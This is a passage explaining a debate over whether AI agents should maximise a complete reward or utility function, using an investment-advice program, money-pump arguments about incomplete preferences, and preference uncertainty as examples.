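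Tan and colleagues discuss several replies from defenders of utility and reward. Silver and colleagues, for example, argued in 2021 that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be expressed as maximising a reward. Tan and colleagues answer that this works only if the description of each state includes all the relevant history. If the program has promised the investor never to buy coal shares, the promise must be part of the state. A defender can add it, but someone still has to anticipate everything that might matter, which is the problem of complete outcomes again.

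Another reply is that incomplete preferences are irrational. Suppose the investor has no preference between an environmental fund and an ordinary one. She might swap the first for the second and later pay £100 to swap back, ending up with the fund she started with and £100 less. Johan Gustafsson used an argument of this kind in 2022 to defend completeness. Elliott Thornley answered that she can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She could have kept the environmental fund for free, so she should refuse to pay £100 to get it back. Under this policy, her choice depends on what she turned down earlier, which violates Gustafsson's principles of rationality.

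A more practical reply is to make the program uncertain about the client's utility function. It would consider many possible functions and ask her a question whenever they ranked different funds highest. Tan and colleagues accept that this uncertainty might prevent some dangerous behaviour. But the program treats every gap in her preferences as missing information, so the method suits only an investor who already knows how much return she would give up.

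The two sides disagree less about everyday tasks. Tan and colleagues accept that a reward function can work well for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. Choosing between two index funds with different fees is probably such a task, but deciding how much of a pension to give up for cleaner rivers may not be.
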